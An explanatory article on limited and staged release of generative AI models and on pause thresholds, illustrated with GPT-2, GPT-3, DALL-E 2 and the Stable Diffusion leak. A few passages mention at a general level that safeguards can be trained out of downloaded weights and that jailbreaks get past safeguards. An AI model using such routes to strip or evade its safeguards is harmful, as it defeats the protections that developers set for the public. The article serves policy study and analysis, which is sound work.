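# Limited release of generative models and pause thresholds set in advance

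## What limited release and a pause threshold are

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, computer code or other material after training on large collections of such material. In a limited release, the developer at first makes less available than it could. It may release a smaller version of the model, offer the model as a service that it runs itself and can switch off, or give access only to approved people. In a general release, by contrast, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. OpenAI set off a debate about limited release in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Developers usually limit a release because people might use the model for phishing, disinformation, faked images of real people or, with stronger systems, weapons.

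A pause threshold is a condition, announced in advance, under which a developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw a model. Several companies have written such conditions into safety frameworks, which are published policies on the risks they test for and how they will respond to them. A developer can also limit releases without such a threshold, by deciding case by case.

### Weights and hosted access

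A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) used to turn a request into an answer. Producing the weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them is cheap, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement.

A developer that offers hosted access keeps the weights on its own servers. Users type into a website or app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for abuse and act on it. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sort the available measures into five groups: barring particular users, capping how often people can use the model, limiting features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. One way to limit features is to add a misuse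 classifier, a program that blocks or flags harmful requests and answers.

None of this works reliably once the weights are public. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. Users can also train the safeguards out of a downloaded model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that one skilled team can then post the version without safeguards for people who could not have made it themselves. A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but it cannot undo that decision.

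Withdrawing a hosted model does not take back answers users have already received, and the developer keeps control only as long as nobody steals the weights. Publishing a model's weights, in turn, does not mean that everyone can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Renting computers lowers that barrier, and for smaller models it is slight.

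### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, whereas public argument often treats it as a choice between open and closed. The levels are based on how developers released their systems between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No use of the model; perhaps no news that it exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
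| Gradual or staged | Part of the system at a time | Every step not yet taken | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Who uses it and what it will answer | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from their own software, sometimes with extra training for their own task | The same, with a record of each user's activity | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Very little once people have copies | Meta's OPT-175B |
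| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Nothing | BLOOM |

Each step down the table makes it easier for outside researchers to audit a system and build on it, but harder for the developer to stop abuse. Solaiman sees drawbacks at the closed end too, where a few rich companies end up deciding what the technology does and the people it affects have little say. In the 2023 survey, the more powerful language models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies, and limits on access became more common after GPT-2.

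The second level doesn't quite fit with the others, because a staged release moves a model through the levels over time. GPT-2 began as a staged release and is now downloadable. The choice between open sign-up and approved users also isn't tied to one level in the table, because a developer can restrict either a hosted service or a download to people it has vetted. It can enforce the restriction well only for the hosted service, since researchers who receive a file tend to share it with colleagues, and the developer can't see them do it.

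### Staging by size, by user group and by ability

In a staged release, the developer leaves time between steps to watch what happens and decide whether to go on. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social harms needs at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version on the assumption that a smaller model is weaker. Before releasing each larger version, it studied possible harms with outside partners.

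In staging by user group, a developer gives more people access to the same model over time. The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way. Citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, it first gave access to vetted security partners, who examined the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some releases happen in steps without being staged in this sense. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Eleven days is long enough to find faults in a service, but by Solaiman's reckoning it is too short for research on how people misuse it.

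A developer can also stage a release by giving different people versions with different abilities or safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such an arrangement for a skill with both harmful and legitimate uses. Users who pass a review get access to a model with the skill through a separate, secured channel, and everyone else gets a version without it. Removing the skill for everyone could make the model useless to researchers who have good reason to want that skill. A milder variant gives all users the same model but sets the misuse classifiers more strictly for unvetted users.

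These methods are easy to combine, and all of them give the developer time to learn something before the next step. None of them determines which discovery would cancel that step, so the developer also needs a threshold.

### The parts of a pause threshold

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets companies base these thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It also includes this requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

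An outsider can make that assessment only if the rule specifies six things: what the developer measures, what level is too high, how long the developer has to respond, what it must do, who decides, and what ends the pause. O'Brien and colleagues show how hard it is to specify all six, using the example of a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. They would measure evidence of actual use, and the threshold would be one demonstrable case of someone using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or to design something harmless using the same abilities. The company would then call an emergency meeting, limit the model to approved customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to the previous generation. The restriction would end when the company had closed the loophole or removed the ability.

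The example sets a measure, a level, an action and an end, but no deadline, so a company could take an hour or a month over its meeting and still keep to the rule. O'Brien and colleagues let each developer choose who decides, and describe the options. Software can act alone where people would be too slow, a named officer can decide, or a company can give many people the power to decide, as Toyota did on its production line, where any worker could pull a cord to stop work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve companies' frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as grave as pausing development, without making clear who had the final say or a veto.

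The condition for ending a pause is easy to neglect. Without one, a developer can resume as soon as the pause becomes inconvenient, and nobody can show that it broke a promise.

### Capability thresholds, safeguard standards and misuse thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, measured in tests, that triggers a required action. For example, a developer might commit to stronger security and closer monitoring if tests show that its model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that capability thresholds are appealing because a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it creates. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that ability is an imperfect stand-in for risk and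 recommend setting the threshold with a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimate.

A safeguard standard is a level of protection that a developer must reach before it releases a model with a given ability. It might require that hired testers work for a thousand hours without finding a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that yields complete instructions for a weapon. Under the approach Stelling and colleagues describe, a model that reaches a stated level of risk must have the matching level of protection, and a company that cannot provide it should pause development or deployment. The company does not have to pause just because a model is very capable, as long as the safeguards hold.

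A misuse threshold is an amount or kind of observed misuse that triggers a required action. The pathogen rule that O'Brien and colleagues propose sets the amount at a single case. A developer can check a model's abilities and safeguards before anyone outside has used it, but can observe misuse only once people are using it, and by the time the threshold triggers, someone may already have been harmed. If the weights have been published, the developer also can no longer withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for models whose weights will be public. They also want developers to test what a well-equipped attacker could get the model to do after further training, as well as how it behaves as released.

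### Pausing a release and halting training

"Pause" can mean that a developer holds a model back by delaying its release, restricts a released model by reducing its users, features or rate of use, or withdraws it by ending all access. If the developer releases a model by publishing its weights, it can only pause the model by holding it back before publication.

Withdrawing a model gets harder the longer it is in use. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model built into hundreds of other products, some of them perhaps used by emergency services.

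Halting training is a separate decision from limiting release, since it stops the developer from making a more capable model. Under Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarised it in early 2026, the company would not release a model at "high" risk and would stop developing it at "critical" risk. A company that holds a model back still has it, so its own staff can use the model and thieves can try to steal the weights.

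### Marginal risk and uplift

Every threshold needs a baseline to compare the model with, because much dangerous information is available without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess this risk for models with public weights. The assessor specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and defences without the model, gives evidence of what the release adds, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied this method to published research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers, and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk, though in some cases the method helped explain why it was low.

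The comparison guards against blaming a model for what a search engine could already do. But if each release adds a little risk to the one before, every release can pass without triggering a pause while the total risk climbs, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise. The same can happen across companies. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring their risk against competitors' models, which would allow the whole industry to relax its standards step by step.

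Uplift is narrower: how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without the model still have web search and other ordinary tools. If they complete 10 percent of a task and those with the model complete 50 percent, U is 5. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value; Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. They would also test the model on its own, to see whether the people contribute anything.

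Such experiments have to use harmless substitutes for the real task, and success at the substitute may not reliably predict success at the real task. It is also difficult to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may turn to commercial chatbots after hours. Either would make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

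Even a clean measurement of how much a model helps a novice doesn't determine when its developer should stop. A ratio of 5 can describe a rise from 1 percent to 5 percent or from 20 percent to 100 percent, and the danger to the public also depends on how many people would try and what stands in their way. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect that a study should be large enough to detect, which is different from a level at which a company should stop. A developer that finds its model doubles a novice's chances has a reason to be careful, but it still has to choose whether to stop at double, at five times, or only after the first confirmed attack. The cases that follow test whether a developer's reason for caution can settle that choice, or whether the stopping point has to be set on some other basis.

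## GPT-2 in 2019: four sizes released over nine months

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it was not willing to publish in full. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It could continue an opening sentence or two in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI judged about half of the model's attempts reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full weights, the training code and the dataset, and would give researchers a much smaller version to experiment with.

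### Why OpenAI held the larger models back

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but a model might make it cheap to do in bulk. In one small demonstration, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews (trained it further on that narrower set of texts), and it then wrote product reviews for a chosen star rating and category.

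OpenAI did not expect to keep such a model out of other hands for long, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish it. It said that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. When it released the next size in May, it added that a staged release would let people study each version, and the effects of releasing it, before the next one came out.

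OpenAI also wanted the field to practise limiting the release of models. It called its decision "an experiment", admitted that it might be wrong, and pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had argued for years about what to publish. It expected the concerns to grow with later models. The practice could still have been useful if GPT-2 had proved harmless, but the need for practice does not determine how long a limited release should last or what should interrupt it.

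### The four releases

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model than the one it feared |
| May | 355 million | Risk of misuse well below that of the full model; many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners since May; no single deciding reason |
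| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the previous size; no strong evidence of misuse; help for research on detection; completing a test case |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later restated them.

For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had considered: how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others would copy the model, any evidence of use "in the wild", what experts inferred about uses nobody could see, demand from people with good purposes, and the views of outsiders. It did not explain how it weighed these factors. At the same time, it gave the two larger versions to partners working on AI and security, so it staged access by user group as well as by model size.

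By August, four universities and research centres were studying the models under agreements with OpenAI. In their early results, readers found GPT-2's articles nearly as believable as real ones. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, but it released the 774 million parameter version anyway. The staged release was having some success as practice in holding back. OpenAI reported speaking with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large model, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs had released only a medium-sized version of its own text generator.

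The full model followed on November 5 (Synced, 2019). Other developers had published larger language models since August, which removed much of the reason to wait. OpenAI said it had still kept to its original plan so that other developers would have a complete staged release to learn from.

### How believable readers found the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with OpenAI from Cornell University, showed people articles by GPT-2 and real articles from the *New York Times*. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for the real ones. A person had generated and selected the GPT-2 articles to imitate a disinformation operation, so the 72 percent figure reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

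The Cornell team later asked people to score the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model. But the only reason to compare the full model with the 774-million version was that OpenAI had already released that version. The small marginal risks were adding up across releases, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version.

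GPT-2's usefulness to a propagandist also depends on how its writing compares with propaganda written by people, not only with real journalism. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tested this with Grover, a model they built on the same design as GPT-2 and trained on news articles (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*). Grover writes an article when given a headline, a date and the name of a website. The researchers gave it these details from real propaganda sites, then had three people rate each article, with 100 articles of each kind. On a scale up to 3, the average score for trustworthiness was 2.19 for the human-written propaganda and 2.42 for Grover's versions. Grover's articles matched their headlines less closely, scoring 2.64 for consistency against 2.85 for the human-written ones, which matters to a propagandist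 with a particular message to spread. The experiment is good evidence that a model of this size could make propaganda sound more trustworthy, but it did not measure whether readers changed their minds.

### Extremists, detectors and the watch for misuse

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each position, and OpenAI concluded that extremist groups could use GPT-2 in the same way. Because researchers had done the fine-tuning, the study showed that this misuse was possible but not whether extremists would attempt it. Automated detectors did poorly on the generated text, though the Middlebury team thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for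 suspicion.

Detection mattered because platforms might tolerate large amounts of machine-written text if they could filter it out. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse on text from fine-tuned models. By November, OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. If a platform checked a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right about 95 percent of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be false. At 99.9 percent, it would wrongly flag only 990 human posts.

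OpenAI acknowledged that a 95 percent detection rate was too low for a detector to be used alone, and wanted people to combine detectors with human judgment and information about where a text came from. It had also found that detectors improve when they train on the output of larger models, and used this as an argument for releasing the largest GPT-2 model.

OpenAI wrote in November that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, that determined people could copy a language model without its help, and that misuse would become more likely if the text became more reliable and coherent. These statements do not show that nobody had misused GPT-2, because anyone could download the released versions and run them in private,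 which left OpenAI with no record of what people asked them to write.

### Copies made by outsiders

The day after the February announcement, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. It had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he reasoned that a copy would take eighty processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) expected replication to take at least a couple of months and thought the delay worthwhile. But he pointed out that the price would stop the wrong people, since a foreign government trying to sway an election could easily pay it and small organisations could not.

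Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 that spring. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money, and Google lent him computing power through a programme for researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish his model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI staff talked with him for an hour but did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by then. This argument persuaded Leahy to give up the release, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, though he kept most of his original views about GPT-2.

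Leahy's model was a poor copy of GPT-2. One standard test measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a set of texts, so lower scores are better. On three such sets GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. In an *Addendum* he said he thought the faults would be easy to fix, but he judged the model no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2. For that reason, a commenter on LessWrong called his restraint purely symbolic. Money and hardware had not guaranteed a working copy. Leahy had still been persuaded by the argument for practising a norm, though not by the argument from GPT-2's own dangers.

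Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the full-size model soon after the August release. Neither had worked on language models before. They rebuilt the dataset from web links that Reddit users had shared, adapted the Grover team's published code, and trained the model with about $50,000 worth of computing, close to Howard's estimate and again supplied by Google. It matched GPT-2 closely on most tests. They published the weights, arguing in *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, that a great many people could do the same and that models of this kind were the best available tool for detecting text generated by other such models. Their dataset was still in use in 2023, when Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* put its downloads at nearly 500,000 a month.

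After that, withholding OpenAI's weights could protect the public only from uses that the students' copy couldn't support. OpenAI had made the copying easier by publishing a paper on its method and by releasing, with the smaller models, a text-encoding tool that the students used. Howard thought that proving something possible is often the hardest part of developing a technology, and OpenAI had done that on the first day. A developer that wants to delay others has to consider what its announcement reveals as well as what releasing the weights would reveal.

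### The Grover team's choice

Rowan Zellers and colleagues faced the same decision in mid-2019 with Grover, a model as large as GPT-2, and chose a more open release. They published the code and the weights of the smaller versions, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Zellers, the lead researcher, explained the choice in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He thought Grover's danger was limited because a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to steer it. He also argued that a serious adversary could train a bigger model, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000, and that defenders needed the weights because Grover was the best available detector of its own writing.

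The experiments support that last point up to a limit. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, a detector built from the largest Grover distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best detector built from other models. Accuracy dropped to about 80 percent when Zellers and colleagues used a detector built from the medium-sized Grover against the largest one. Releasing smaller models first could therefore leave defenders with weak detectors and give the advantage to an attacker who trained a large model. OpenAI had partly addressed this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each size of GPT-2 at each of several settings, which researchers could use to train detectors without having the weights.

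Zellers acknowledged that checking every applicant took a long time, and that his team had made up the rules alone, so the next group with a larger model might choose different ones. He wanted researchers to agree on norms, perhaps by having a paper's reviewers vote on whether to release its model. The team also published the largest Grover after other large models had come out.

### Hype, closed science and the missing test

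Many academics who worked on language thought that OpenAI had withheld an unremarkable model to get attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a field split between those who saw "a smart precaution" and those who saw a publicity stunt. OpenAI weakened its case by demonstrating the full model to some journalists while most researchers could use only the small one. Howard agreed that GPT-2 made no real advance in method, but thought the academics had missed why it mattered. Everyone he showed it to outside the field was astonished. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish from outside, and it could have been right about the risk even if it enjoyed the publicity.

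Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that other researchers need the code and weights to check a result and build on it, and that an influential laboratory could lead others into secrecy. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He reasoned that people are harder to fool once they know photographs can be faked, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect them from it. Society had adapted to Photoshop, and he expected it to adapt to generated text too. He also thought OpenAI had made GPT-2 look better than it was by choosing its best samples. He later issued a correction, saying he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the chosen ones.

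Eric Zelikman replied two weeks later in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that the comparison with Photoshop fails on scale, because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Photoshop argument also depends on the public learning faster than the fakes improve, which nobody had tested. Ryan Lowe of McGill University asked in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) whether researchers should wait for someone to use their work maliciously before deciding how to handle it.

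The two sides had no agreed test for when a text generator is too dangerous to publish. Zhang saw nothing in the samples that a malicious person could use directly, while OpenAI saw a risk in similar ones. Howard, after setting out both cases, wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. Zhang suggested that if OpenAI believed the public needed time to prepare, it should commit to a specific release date. This would have made the delay predictable, but committed OpenAI to publishing even if serious misuse turned up in the meantime.

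Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, revisited the decision in 2024, by then at Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing the decision to a bet on the financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Clark saw a serious problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported the 2019 proposal that governments monitor AI more systematically.

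### A plan with no stopping point

OpenAI came closest to setting a pause threshold in August 2019. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but wrote that findings from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, "could change this". OpenAI only implied what it would do in either case, and did not specify how much misuse would be too much, how quickly it would respond, who would decide, or what conditions would allow the release to go ahead after a delay.

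OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in the same post that announced a finding by its partner Middlebury that extremists could turn the model to their purposes. The release may have been right, given the copies already in circulation, but nobody could check the decision against a rule because OpenAI had set no pause threshold in advance. OpenAI had also published the accuracy a detector would need to work, but it released the model with a detector that fell short because it had never made that figure a condition of release.

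The lack of known misuse of the smaller versions did not show that the full model would be safe to release. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text became more coherent, and had held the full model back for that reason. If spammers found the 774 million parameter version not worth the trouble, there would have been no misuse to find, whatever the full model could do. That version had also been available for less than three months. Even perfect monitoring would have put a limit only on misuse of that version, and how much anyone can conclude from finding no cases is a separate statistical question.

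The full model was a better source of evidence, because OpenAI could test it and share it with partners before releasing it. The credibility scores and the detection rate came from such tests, and both would have been natural measures for a threshold set in advance, while OpenAI could still withhold the weights. OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next language models. In 2025, Lambert's *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* described the company as preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

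## Hosted access, waiting lists and leaked weights, 2020 to 2023

After GPT-2, developers mostly staged their releases by user group instead of model size. OpenAI kept the weights of its next models on its own servers and gave access to people on waiting lists. The startup Stability AI and the social media company Meta let approved researchers download weights, which soon leaked. Anthropic and OpenAI also held models back because they feared a release would make rivals move faster. All of these arrangements had ended by August 2023.

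### GPT-3's private beta

OpenAI opened its API, which ran models from the GPT-3 family, on June 11, 2020, but only to people whose applications it accepted. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for its research, and the models were so expensive to run that few organisations apart from large companies could have used the weights. Hosting also allowed OpenAI to narrow access if a use proved harmful.

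Customers had to pass another review before launching a product built on GPT-3. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how open-ended it was and how the customer would deal with misuse. They were most wary of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The rule applied to individual customers, and OpenAI named no overall level of misuse at which it would shrink or close the beta.

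OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by late September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021, more than 300 apps were producing 4.5 billion words a day with GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, crediting "progress with safeguards", such as a free content filter and models that followed instructions better, but it gave no figure for misuse (OpenAI, 2021).

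A few months later, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported stopping "hundreds of actors" who had tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations relied on long articles. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater risk.

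OpenAI could not have learned this from its own records for GPT-2, because that model's weights were public. The unexpected misuses also show a weakness in thresholds that name the misuse in advance, since a threshold for disinformation would not have covered the medical spam. The count of "hundreds of actors" could have risen through better detection alone. It also can't be used to work out how common misuse was, because OpenAI published neither the number of users it had checked nor an estimate of how many abusers it had missed.

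OpenAI said it had ended the waiting list after gaining confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse. It could have made open sign-up depend on a test in which staff sent disguised abusive requests from ordinary accounts and measured how many the safeguards caught and how quickly. Sign-up would have opened once both figures reached a published level, though the company would still have had to choose that level. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT to anyone who signed up. Vetted access to a leading model returned in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

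### DALL-E 2's waiting list

OpenAI disclosed more numbers for DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. Access began in April 2022 with up to 400 people. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, these included 200 employees, 165 "company friends" such as board members and relatives of staff, ten creative professionals and a few researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that such a list could favour certain groups.

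| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | Up to 400 chosen users | Few enough for people to review the images |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 more each week | Low rate of flagged images; improved filters |
| July 20 | One million people, invited over several weeks | More accurate filters; blocks on realistic faces and public figures |
| September 28 | Anyone who signed up | Stronger filters; new ways to detect and stop misuse |

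In the May announcement, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) wrote that users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, less than 0.05 percent had been flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. Together, these figures imply a confirmed rate below 0.015 percent, or fewer than 450 violations even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images.

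The rate counted only flagged violations. It also came from a small group of people whom OpenAI had chosen largely because it trusted them, and whom it had asked not to share realistic images of faces. The rate was therefore weak evidence of how a million strangers would behave.

OpenAI expanded access to DALL·E 2 quickly. In May 2022 it announced that it was admitting 1,000 people a week, and two months later it started inviting a million. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) and *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) both described new safeguards but did not update the misuse rate. The waiting list ended on September 28, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) confirmed. By then, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day.

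OpenAI could easily have turned its reason for admitting more users into a numerical limit, since it was already measuring the rate of confirmed violations. It could have promised to stop admitting people if that rate rose above a stated level. But it would have had to decide whether to limit the rate or the total, because the number of victims could have grown with the service even if the rate stayed the same. If people had downloaded or shared all 2 million daily images, a rate of 0.015 percent would have meant 300 confirmed violations a day.

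The original limit of 400 users was easier to derive from its purpose. If reviewers can check 10,000 images a day and each user makes 25, the service can admit 400 people and still have every image checked. (The 10,000 and 25 are illustrative; OpenAI did not publish its reviewers' capacity.) This kind of limit stops making sense once a developer uses software to choose which images people review, as it must when users make millions a day.

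### Shevlane's case for structured access

OpenAI linked the limits on DALL-E 2 to "structured access", an approach that Toby Shevlane had set out earlier in 2022. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presented it as a middle course between publishing a model's weights and withholding the model. Withholding a model would keep outsiders from studying its dangers or benefiting from it. Under structured access, people use a hosted copy under the developer's rules, and the developer prevents them from copying the model or modifying it to escape those rules.

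Shevlane's main argument relied on the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects become clear, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that hosts its model can release it, learn that it is causing serious harm, and then narrow or withdraw access. Waiting for evidence of misuse is therefore more reasonable than it would be with published weights.

Outside researchers might object that prompting a model is a poor way to study it. Shevlane wanted developers to let researchers analyze models remotely, examine versions saved during training and use special accounts with deeper access. He also suggested that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow, because OpenAI alone was making those decisions for GPT-3.

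Structured access lets a developer stop providing a model, but Shevlane did not specify how much harm should require the developer to do so. Hosted access has since become the usual way to sell models whose weights the developer keeps private. However, it can't limit what people do with a competitor's model, and DALL-E 2 soon had a competitor that anyone could download.

### Stable Diffusion leaks in August 2022

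Stability AI and its partners built Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and planned to publish it after testing. More than 10,000 people tried a beta version and made 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company then let approved researchers download the weights from Hugging Face. Just over a thousand got access, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The model ran on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, so the cost of hardware would have stopped few people from running leaked weights.

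Solaiman dates the leak to 12 days after the first hosted release. If the August 17 date in AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* is right, the weights appeared on the message board 4chan only about a week after researchers could first download them. Users there made fake pornographic images of celebrities. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022).

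On August 22, Stability AI published a version of Stable Diffusion with slightly more training. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described two safeguards. A licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier removed unwanted images by default, though users could adjust it or switch it off.

The leak brought public access forward by only a few days, but it defeated the purpose of the researcher stage, which was to keep the model with approved people while Stability prepared the public release. A simple check of whether anyone without approval had obtained the weights could have detected the failure, but once someone had, holding back the slightly improved version would have protected very few people. A useful threshold would have had to apply before the first download, for example by requiring that testers be unable to produce fake nudes of real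 people even after removing the classifier.

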